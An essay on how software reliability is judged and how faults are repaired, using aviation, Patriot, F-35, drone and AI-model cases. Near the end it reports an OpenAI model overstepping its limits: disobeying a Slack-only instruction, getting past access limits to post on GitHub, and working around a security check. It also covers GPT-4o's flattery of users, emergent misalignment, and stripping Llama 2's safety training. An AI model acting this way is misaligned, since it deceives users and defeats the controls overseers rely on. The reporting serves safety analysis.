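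Returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Once engineers have removed those, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite Edward Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs came from fixing a few frequent faults found early, and that a typical user of software that had been in use for a long time would do better to wait for a problem than to install every fix.

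That advice makes sense for one customer with one computer. But if a million computers run the same program all year, each of those 5,000-year faults appears about 200 times.

Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, repairs cut the chance of failure per input from 98 percent after the first bug to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd bug appeared. Even the quickest of the six would have to run for 45,000 years before its last bug appeared.

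The National Research Council found growth models reasonable for planning how much testing a weapon will need and, if analysts check the assumptions, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that they fail beyond the very near future. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise consider such models for driverless cars valuable for planning but not for assessing safety.

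### Extending use a little at a time

Driverless cars have the same problem as aircraft. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a driverless car would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is as safe as those drivers. Engineers who were already 90 percent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would still need 69 million miles without a death.

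Bishop and colleagues suggest that a company needs only enough confidence in its cars' safety for the next period of use, rather than proof on the first day that they will be safe for their whole working life. If that period goes well, the larger record can justify a longer one. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

Their calculation starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all, judged before anyone uses it. Suppose that is 90 percent. The analyst then assumes the worst about the other 10 percent, which is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to cause trouble soon. For a future period five times as long as the past one, the worst such fault would have about a 69 percent chance of staying hidden until now and an 11 percent chance of staying hidden to the end. The probability of no accident in the next period is therefore

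(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.11) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94.

So a year of safe operation supports 94 percent confidence in the next five years, provided the fleet stays the same size. A company that wants 95 percent confidence can use the same method to see how far ahead its record reaches:

| Future use, compared with past use | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
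| Five times as much | 92% |
| A hundred times as much | 95% |

In the first row, a company that thinks its system is as likely as not to contain a dangerous fault can still justify a small extension of use. In the last row, a company that wants to be 95 percent confident about a hundred times as much use has to be about 95 percent confident before it starts, so the record adds almost nothing.

A growing fleet also uses up the allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, a safe year supports the required confidence for only about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. For a test programme that starts with 80 percent confidence and requires 90, Bishop and colleagues describe running one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months would justify 39 more, or a little over four months for the nine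 cars.

AI companies often expand use much faster than this. Suppose a lab gives a model to 10,000 people for a month without an accident, and its prior confidence justifies five times that much further use. If it then releases the model to 100 million people, they will reach that limit in about 22 minutes. Their use also provides evidence, but this helps only if the lab can detect a failure that quickly, and a victim of fraud may not notice for weeks.

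Gradual extension is best at catching gross mistakes. In a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini asked listeners to suppose that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident on each flight, while the other 10 percent have a 1 in 100 chance. The first passengers on a new type would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. A bad type would very probably crash within 500 flights, so after 500 safe flights the risk on the next one falls to about 1 in 135,000. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as real cases in which assessments made before use were badly wrong.

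This is a strong argument for some learning from use and for keeping the first group of users small, since they bear most of the risk that the assessment was wrong.

The method requires that the system and its use stay the same, that past uses resemble future ones, and that there have been no accidents. A single accident destroys the confidence the record had built up. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold for a heavy truck in a mine, which does a simple job in a controlled place. For a car sold to the public, they think the conditions may hold only during short periods of early operation. They also warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may not make it safer, and that its failure rate could rise and fall without clear improvement.

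A frontier model resembles the truck in the mine even less. It makes mistakes every day, so nobody could call it free of faults. A lab might still apply the method to one narrowly defined disaster, such as a model giving a novice the missing step in making a biological weapon, but the lab would first need a good reason for its prior confidence.

### New uses and deliberate attacks

A repaired system can still fail more often when its conditions change. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapon that engineers test and repair in cold weather, then test again in the heat. The weapon has fewer faults than before, but it may fail more often because heat triggers the ones that remain. New functions can have a similar effect. If a model has handled a billion conversations without failing, that record is little evidence of how it will behave when a customer lets it send payments.

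The rule of three also assumes that uses arrive roughly at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose one ordinary message in 10 billion contains, by chance, a phrase that gets past a model's safeguards. At 700 million messages a week, someone would stumble on it about once every 14 weeks. An attacker who finds the phrase can use it a thousand times in an afternoon, or post it online for thousands of other people to use. The model's failure rate would then rise enormously, even though the model had not changed. Armies have always had this problem, because an enemy who discovers that jamming throws off a helicopter's navigation will jam it as often as possible.

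Bridge builders can allow for uncertainty by making bridges stronger than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is harder with software because it tends to fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than under excessive measurable stress. A lab should hire people to attack its model, but a failed attack shows only that those people did not find a way in. Counting a million failed attempts as a million independent trials would overstate the evidence, since the next attacker can learn from all of them.

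### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a group of human clerks, and this weakens the evidence from a large number of uses. If a model answers the same question correctly a million times, the lab has learned a great deal about how it handles that question but very little about how it handles others.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents that do office-type work, takes account of this. It derives its test cases from 76 tasks and estimates the uncertainty in its results by repeatedly sampling whole tasks at random, keeping each task's cases together. This gives a more realistic estimate than treating every run as independent. In the extreme case where all the runs of a task succeed or fail together, 76 tasks provide only 76 independent trials. Even a perfect score would then leave a failure rate of up to about 4 percent possible,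 no matter how many times the agent repeated each task.

Resampling works well for failures that occur fairly often, but it can't estimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet, because any sample drawn from a record with no failures will also have none. To estimate that risk, a lab has to go back to the rule of three and count the truly separate trials.

When test results are correlated, an occasional failure can also be more reassuring than an unbroken run of successes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that successes come in streaks, so a long run without failures might be one of them. If the system fails now and then, but never twice in a row, streaks become less likely, and the many successes become better evidence that failures are rare.

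Engineers have tried to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write programs for the same job and using the majority result. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe a test of this assumption of independence by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

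Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and the programs fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would overestimate the system's safety by a factor of more than 300.

When a lab uses one AI model to monitor another, the two may miss the same things if they learned from much the same text. The lab therefore can't estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates, which would assume that the failures are independent. It has to measure how often the monitor fails in cases where the first model has failed.

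### What an old record is worth after an update

With each new version, it is uncertain how much of the old record still counts. The harm from a bad repair to safety-critical software has no upper limit, so Littlewood and Strigini would trust a repair only after the software had run for a long time without a failure that the repair caused. They also report evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make the software worse as better.

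A lab might instead point to its record as a developer, arguing that its next model will be acceptably safe because all its earlier ones were. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the eleventh is not safe. Even that is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes all the products are alike.

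If a company has good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, some of the old evidence should still carry over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much, using the example of a driverless car that has operated safely through autumn and winter and is about to begin spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of what the car meets in the colder months and 9 percent in the warmer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that it will be no less safe. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free situations from before the change count as much as about 120 from after it.

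Collecting more evidence from the old season soon stops helping. With 200 clean situations in the new season, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean situations from the old season raises this to 89.9 percent, and further ones add little. This is mainly because the assessor doubts how well the two seasons compare, which more driving in the old season cannot settle. A lab with a billion conversations on its last model faces much the same limit when it assesses a new one.

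The example is also easy, because the car does not change and the roads get safer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A new AI model usually differs from the last in its training and abilities, and people soon put it to new uses, so a lab would need separate grounds for being 90 percent confident that the new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor. Before release, the lab can get those grounds only from its own tests and analysis.

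## From fault to fix: detection, repair and delivery

Tests never find every fault, so users encounter some after release. The harm depends partly on how long each fault lasts. To remove one, somebody has to notice a failure, diagnose its cause, repair the fault, test the repair and deliver it to every user. The fault can keep causing failures until the repair has reached them all.

### Estimating the failures before a fix

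Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, people use it *u* times a day, and its developers have a chance *d* of noticing any one failure. On average they notice the first one after 1/*d* failures. If they then need *T* days to diagnose, repair, test and deliver, another *puT* failures happen in the meantime. The expected total is

1/*d* + *puT*.

If an AI service has 100 million uses a day, a fault that appears once in a million uses will cause 100 failures a day. If the company notices one failure in 100, it will take about a day to notice the fault. If the fix then takes four days, there will be 400 more failures, or 500 in all.

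| Case | Failures before anyone notices | Failures during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| The company notices one failure in 10 | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| The fix takes one day | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both improvements | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Only a million uses a day | 100 | 4 | 104 |

In the busy service, most of the failures happen while engineers are working on the fix, so speeding up the repair helps most. In the quiet service, it takes about 100 days for anyone to notice the fault, and nearly all the failures happen before then, so a faster repair would make almost no difference.

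The estimate assumes that one report is enough to diagnose the fault and that the first repair works. If each repair has an even chance of failing or of introducing an equally common fault, the developers will need two rounds on average, and the 500 failures become about 1,000. The estimate also leaves out warnings, which take little effort. Developers who can't yet repair a fault can often tell users how to avoid it, and a clear warning can reach people long before new software does.

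### A clock error at Dhahran

The US Army designed its Patriot air defence missile to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, and expected crews to move every few hours to avoid being found. But in the 1991 Gulf War, it kept Patriots at fixed sites in Saudi Arabia and Israel to stop Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. Some crews left their systems running for days.

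GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains what went wrong. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer treated it as a Scud and tracked it. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and the time of the last radar detection.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, then converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost slightly less than a millionth of the running time. The longer the computer ran, the larger this error became and the further the range gate shifted from the target.

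| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

An earlier repair had made the problem worse. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the code but not in others. If every part had used the same slightly wrong time, most of the error would have cancelled out.

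The American batteries were poorly equipped to notice the fault because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them because they believed a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

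The Army learned about the fault two weeks before the attack at Dhahran and repaired the software quickly. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. But they confirmed that accuracy had suffered, corrected the calculation and released new software on 16 February. Quick changes were routine for them, and they modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict.

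Officials did not, however, use the Israeli data to work out how long a Patriot could safely run. The range gate's shift was proportional to running time, so a 20 percent shift after eight hours meant a 50 percent shift after about 20 hours, when the system could no longer track a Scud. On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that better software was coming, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail.

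By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours. The error in its range gate was about five times the limit for tracking. The battery did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. The Army had taken five days to produce it and ten to deliver it. Officials attributed the delivery delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

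The crew could have removed the error without any new software. Turning the computer off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the shift to about 55 metres. A commander had good reason not to switch off a radar during a missile war, but installing each software change meant shutting the system down for at least an hour or two. If the warning had included the figure of 20 hours, a crew could have weighed a minute without radar against running a system that would certainly lose its target.

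A restart might not have saved the soldiers, since a battery that tracks a Scud can still miss it. Later in 1992, GAO found that the strongest evidence supported a warhead kill in only about 9 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the war. Too few engagements had been recorded to judge the rest reliably.

It is also hard to argue that only combat could have revealed this fault. The clock drifted in the same way every time, so engineers could have seen the drift by leaving a computer on for four days. They had little reason to run that test while the Army planned to move its Patriots every few hours, but they should have run it when the Army changed the plan and placed the systems at permanent sites. GAO reports that an endurance test had taken place by September 1991, after the war.

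### Repairs that break other functions

The F-35 programme has had more trouble with the repair itself. It planned to send new software to its jets every six months, with each update correcting faults and adding functions. It took this idea from commercial "agile" development, in which programmers deliver small changes often.

In 2021 the programme was still sending units "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested" software, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for that fiscal year. It often cut developmental testing short, so operational testers were examining versions that combat units were already receiving. Those units found critical faults themselves. The updates often made the software less stable or damaged functions they were not meant to change.

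Engineers guard against such damage with regression testing, rerunning old tests on new software to check that everything still works. DOT&E found that the programme had not given its developmental testers enough money to do this thoroughly. The programme had hoped to replace some flights with laboratory work, but Lockheed Martin's laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough targets at once. Testers kept finding new faults as engineers repaired old ones, so the number of open faults had not fallen much since the main development phase ended.

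The programme gave up the six-month schedule and allowed a year for the next version, 30R08. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* compares three versions as of the end of September 2025 and shows that the extra time was not nearly enough.

| Version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
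| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not yet released | No |

DOT&E describes the work on this series of software as nearly four years of "fly-fix-fly". In February 2024 the operational testers halted their tests of 30R08, citing two critical faults and poor stability, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024. They allowed limited testing again that October. In fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on the new version, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. But the latest build was more stable, and in September 2025 the testers began the full missions they needed to judge it.

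In 2021, pilots in combat units were finding faults in software that testers had not finished checking. By 2025, test crews were finding the faults in 30R08, because the programme had not released it. That is much closer to Leveson's rule that test pilots should bear the risks of trial and error. But the combat units had to wait, and DOT&E says that no new combat capability reached the fleet in fiscal 2025. Pilots also keep flying with known faults while the repairs are in testing, which can take years.

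In an earlier assessment, DOT&E blamed the fly-fix-fly pattern mostly on laboratories, test aircraft and development processes that could not keep up with the planned pace. More careful programming alone would therefore not have removed the delay. The operational testers need eight fully equipped jets for most missions, which means paying for 12, since some are always out of service. Contract and funding delays have made it hard to provide even eight. Each extra build also needs flights on these scarce aircraft, so a failed repair delays the tests of every other repair.

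Some failures never enter the repair process, even though users notice them. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The jet's maintenance system cannot record the reset automatically, and pilots seldom record one by hand because the procedure is cumbersome and official policy is to rely on the automatic system. DOT&E's 2024 assessment reported that only the contractor's tools could identify these resets. The official reliability figures therefore leave them out. In the estimate above, *d* has to mean the chance that news of a failure reaches someone who can repair it, and that chance may be small even when every user sees the failure.

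### The F-35 programme's answer

The F-35 programme office objected that a DOT&E report, probably the one for fiscal 2024, "highlights shortcomings without adequately addressing the corrective actions", according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*. The office said it had responded to every observation and made tangible progress.

Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who took over the programme in July 2025, went further and conceded that software had grown in complexity faster than the programme could integrate and test it. "We are breaking that cycle", he told a Senate subcommittee in June 2026, in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (Masiello, 2026). He promised more testing capacity, better development methods and releases on a predictable calendar.

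A release schedule alone is unlikely to help, because the six-month schedule failed. It could work if the programme drops unfinished functions from a release instead of shortening the tests. The extra capacity matters more, but in fiscal 2025 DOT&E still considered the funding for aircraft and simulator models inadequate.

Masiello also told the senators that the programme had fielded 22 of the 55 capabilities in its current modernisation plan, including seven in the previous year's software upgrade, and that six more were due that summer (Military Times, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*, 2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with DOT&E's finding that fiscal 2025 brought no new combat capability. The upgrade may have come after that fiscal year ended in September, or the two offices may count capabilities differently.

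The newest jets carry a set of computers and displays called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). The software at first ran so badly on TR-3 that the services refused to accept the jets for a year. In July 2024 the services began accepting them with a cut-down version of the software, which left out some combat functions that already worked on older jets. By the end of September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 aircraft with TR-3, none of them ready for combat.

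This was a more cautious way to field unfinished software than the one DOT&E criticised in 2021, because pilots could train on the jets without relying on them in war. It also let production continue, but jets limited to training do not replace ones that can fight. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* announced "the completion of TR-3" in January 2026, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* reported in June that the newer jets still could not fly in combat.

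The limits on TR-3 jets also affect the readiness figures. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time that an F-35 could perform all its missions fell from 38 to 25 percent, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026). Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on accepting jets with unfinished software, but corrosion and shortages of spare parts also contributed. The fielded version was still useful despite the trouble with the next one. More than 650 American F-35s did not have the new computers, and F-35s had flown extensively against Iran, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

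### Drone software in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the strongest case for repairing software in the field. Russian forces keep changing how they jam radio links and satellite navigation, so a drone that worked last month may fail today. No test range can fully reproduce next month's jamming, and soldiers who wait for a finished product have to fight without it in the meantime.

Some updates have been very fast. In April 2022 Dave Tremper, then in charge of electronic warfare policy at the Pentagon, described SpaceX's response to Russian jamming of Starlink, the satellite internet service on which many Ukrainian units depend. He said that by the day after news of the jamming appeared, the company had changed its software and the jamming no longer worked. He wanted the American military to be able to do the same.

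The enemy adapts quickly as well. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming, the figure was 6 percent. If every countermeasure took six weeks, the enemy could introduce eight during a one-year test programme, and the results might be out of date.

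Field learning in Ukraine also involves many failures. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated in November 2022 that a small quadcopter survived about three flights. In May 2023 they put Ukraine's losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month. In February 2025 they reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. They also reported that drones accounted for well over half of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying.

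Those numbers are tolerable because an attack drone carries no crew, often costs only a few hundred dollars and is meant to be destroyed. Suppose a unit launches 50 a day and 35 of them fail because of one kind of jamming. The unit loses 140 drones if the fix takes four days and nearly 13,000 if it takes a year. Thorough testing would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify the larger loss.

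The pilots also notice most failures at once, since the picture on the screen breaks up or the drone misses. Finding the cause is harder. Jamming, a weak battery and a software fault can all cause a blank screen, and the drone's records are usually lost with it. A team that misjudges the cause may fix the wrong problem in its next update.

The most valuable change may be software that lets a drone steer itself over the last stretch to its target, where jamming is often worst. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this software raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Its developers could draw on frequent results from real attacks, more than any laboratory could have supplied.

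But sending a weapon to Ukraine does not guarantee that its makers will learn fast enough. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius in 2024, after the attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, crashed and missed their targets. The soldiers using them had taken the risks of an early product without getting a fix in time to help them.

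Ukraine's case depends on conditions that the other examples lack. The F-35 has a pilot on board, and the Patriot battery at Dhahran was protecting people who had no other defence against a Scud. Engineers could not let either system fail thousands of times a month while they looked for a fix. Even in Ukraine, developers can often spend an afternoon testing an update against captured jammers before releasing it, and they should do so even when the update is urgent.

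### Hosted models and published weights

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can deliver a repair faster than an army can, because users don't have to install anything. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update this way, whereas the US Army had to fly corrected Patriot missile software to Saudi Arabia in 1991.

Suppose the company in the first example can roll back in about two and a half hours once it notices the fault. About ten failures would occur during the rollback, compared with 100 before anyone noticed. A company with a good rollback system would therefore gain more from better detection than from faster delivery.

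Rollback fixes only faults that the last update introduced. If every earlier version can also help someone write malicious software, there is no safe version to restore. The company can filter out some requests while it works on the model, though the filter may also block legitimate requests. Rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending a payment or deleting a customer's files.

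A lasting repair may require retraining, which, like a software fix on the F-35, can break something that worked before. A programmer can often see which lines of code a correction changes, but training adjusts a huge number of parameters at once, and no one can tell from those adjustments everything the model will do differently. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84 percent of the time, and the June version 51 percent. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over those months.

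Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that such results showed a change in the model's behaviour, not a loss of ability. That is a fair scientific point, but for a customer whose product relied on the old behaviour, the update is a regression either way.

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions with malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had chosen harmful training data, so an ordinary repair is unlikely to have such severe effects. Still, a company that retrains a model to fix the code it writes should also retest it on unrelated subjects, such as medicine.

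Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer fix it quickly for every user. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not reach the copies already on people's own computers. A company that publishes its weights deliberately has the same problem from the first day. It can release a corrected model, but each user decides whether to switch.

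If 30 percent of the use in the first example stayed with the old version, the fault would still cause 30 failures a day, or about 11,000 a year, after the company repaired it. The company would also have trouble noticing the fault, because it does not see what people do with their copies. Users who want the dangerous behaviour can also restore it. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

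Open weights also have advantages. A hospital that has tested a particular version can keep using exactly that version, and no surprise update will break it. Outside researchers can examine the weights, find faults that the company missed and publish repairs. These repairs help most with faults that users want to remove, and do little about misuse, since a criminal has no reason to install them.

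### What AI companies must report

Until recently, an AI company that found a dangerous fault could generally decide whether to tell a government. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

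- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

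Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to track, document and report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. They must report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines in August 2026. The Act itself sets no number of days for these models, but a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives deadlines for a first report:

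| Incident involving the model | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that have not signed still have the legal duty but can propose another way to meet it.

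These rules should make it harder for a company to hide a disaster. They are less suited to preventing the first one, because most of the categories require that someone has already been hurt or something damaged. The Israeli data of 11 February 1991 showed a range gate drifting off target, but did not show that anyone had been hurt. Under definitions like these, the Patriot office would probably have had nothing to report until the barracks was hit. Even if the data had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 26 February, the day the software arrived.

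Both duties begin only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that publishes its weights and never sees how people use them may have little to report. The reports go to governments, whereas at Dhahran the crew needed the warning. Neither rule requires a company to tell its users, or other labs with similar models, what it has found. California's emergency office is due to publish anonymous summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

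American aviation collects warnings much earlier. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, controllers and mechanics can report near misses and mistakes that hurt nobody. Those who report promptly get some protection from penalties. NASA removes the names and sends out alerts, so another crew can learn of a hazard before it causes a crash.

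## Faults only use could show, and tests that were skipped

A company can limit the harm from a fault by repairing it quickly, but some users will already have encountered it. Whether that was avoidable depends on what the developers could have known before release.

### Three classes of surprise

A fault that surprises its developers belongs to one of three classes, depending on what they could have known about the condition that triggers it.

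| Class | Before release | Example | Did developers need real use to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | Nobody could have specified the condition | Next month's Russian jamming, for a Ukrainian drone | Yes |
| Too costly | Developers knew the condition but could not afford to test it | Trajectories that the Peacekeeper missile's 20 or so test flights could not cover | Only if the test would have cost more than the harm |
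| Skipped | A test or warning was available, and release went ahead anyway | Faults that combat units found in F-35 software after the programme cut its tests short | No |

Whether only use could have shown a fault depends on the condition that triggers it, and testers don't have to predict the failure itself. For example, the endurance test that the Army ran only after Dhahran could have revealed the Patriot's clock error without anyone suspecting the clock.

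The claim that developers needed real use to learn about a fault is fully justified only if the fault was unforeseeable. The claim is weaker if they skipped a test because it cost too much, since the developer saves money while users suffer the failures. Outsiders therefore have reason to check a developer's view that a test was too expensive. Even when a fault was unforeseeable, somebody had to use the system to find it, but fifty volunteers might have been enough.

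### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This fault is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

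OpenAI first blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a longer account that described the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to give more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

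Staff had tested the combined model before launch:

| Evidence before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, a live comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

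The live comparison could not have settled the matter. It counted things like thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model. Flattery wins approval, so the comparison measured much the same thing that training had rewarded, and a larger trial would have been more precise but just as misleading.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and its testers' unease. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call".

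Skipped tests could have revealed most of this fault before release. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Testers could easily have run a basic test by giving both versions a series of bad plans and counting how often each version praised them.

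OpenAI did learn something from use about how serious the fault was. The company says it had realised how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. But it could have learned this from conversations with the version already in service.

After the rollback, OpenAI added evaluations of sycophancy to its release process. It promised that behavioural problems, including deception and personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the live comparison looked good. Until then, it had used evaluations of deception mostly to track progress. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

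### A model built to run for days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. OpenAI had designed a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The company let its own staff use the model on a limited basis and monitored what happened.

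Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. On one task, a public contest in training small language models, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour getting past the limits on outside access, then posted to GitHub. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and openly wrote that it was doing so. Safeguards that judged one action at a time worked poorly against this behavior, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

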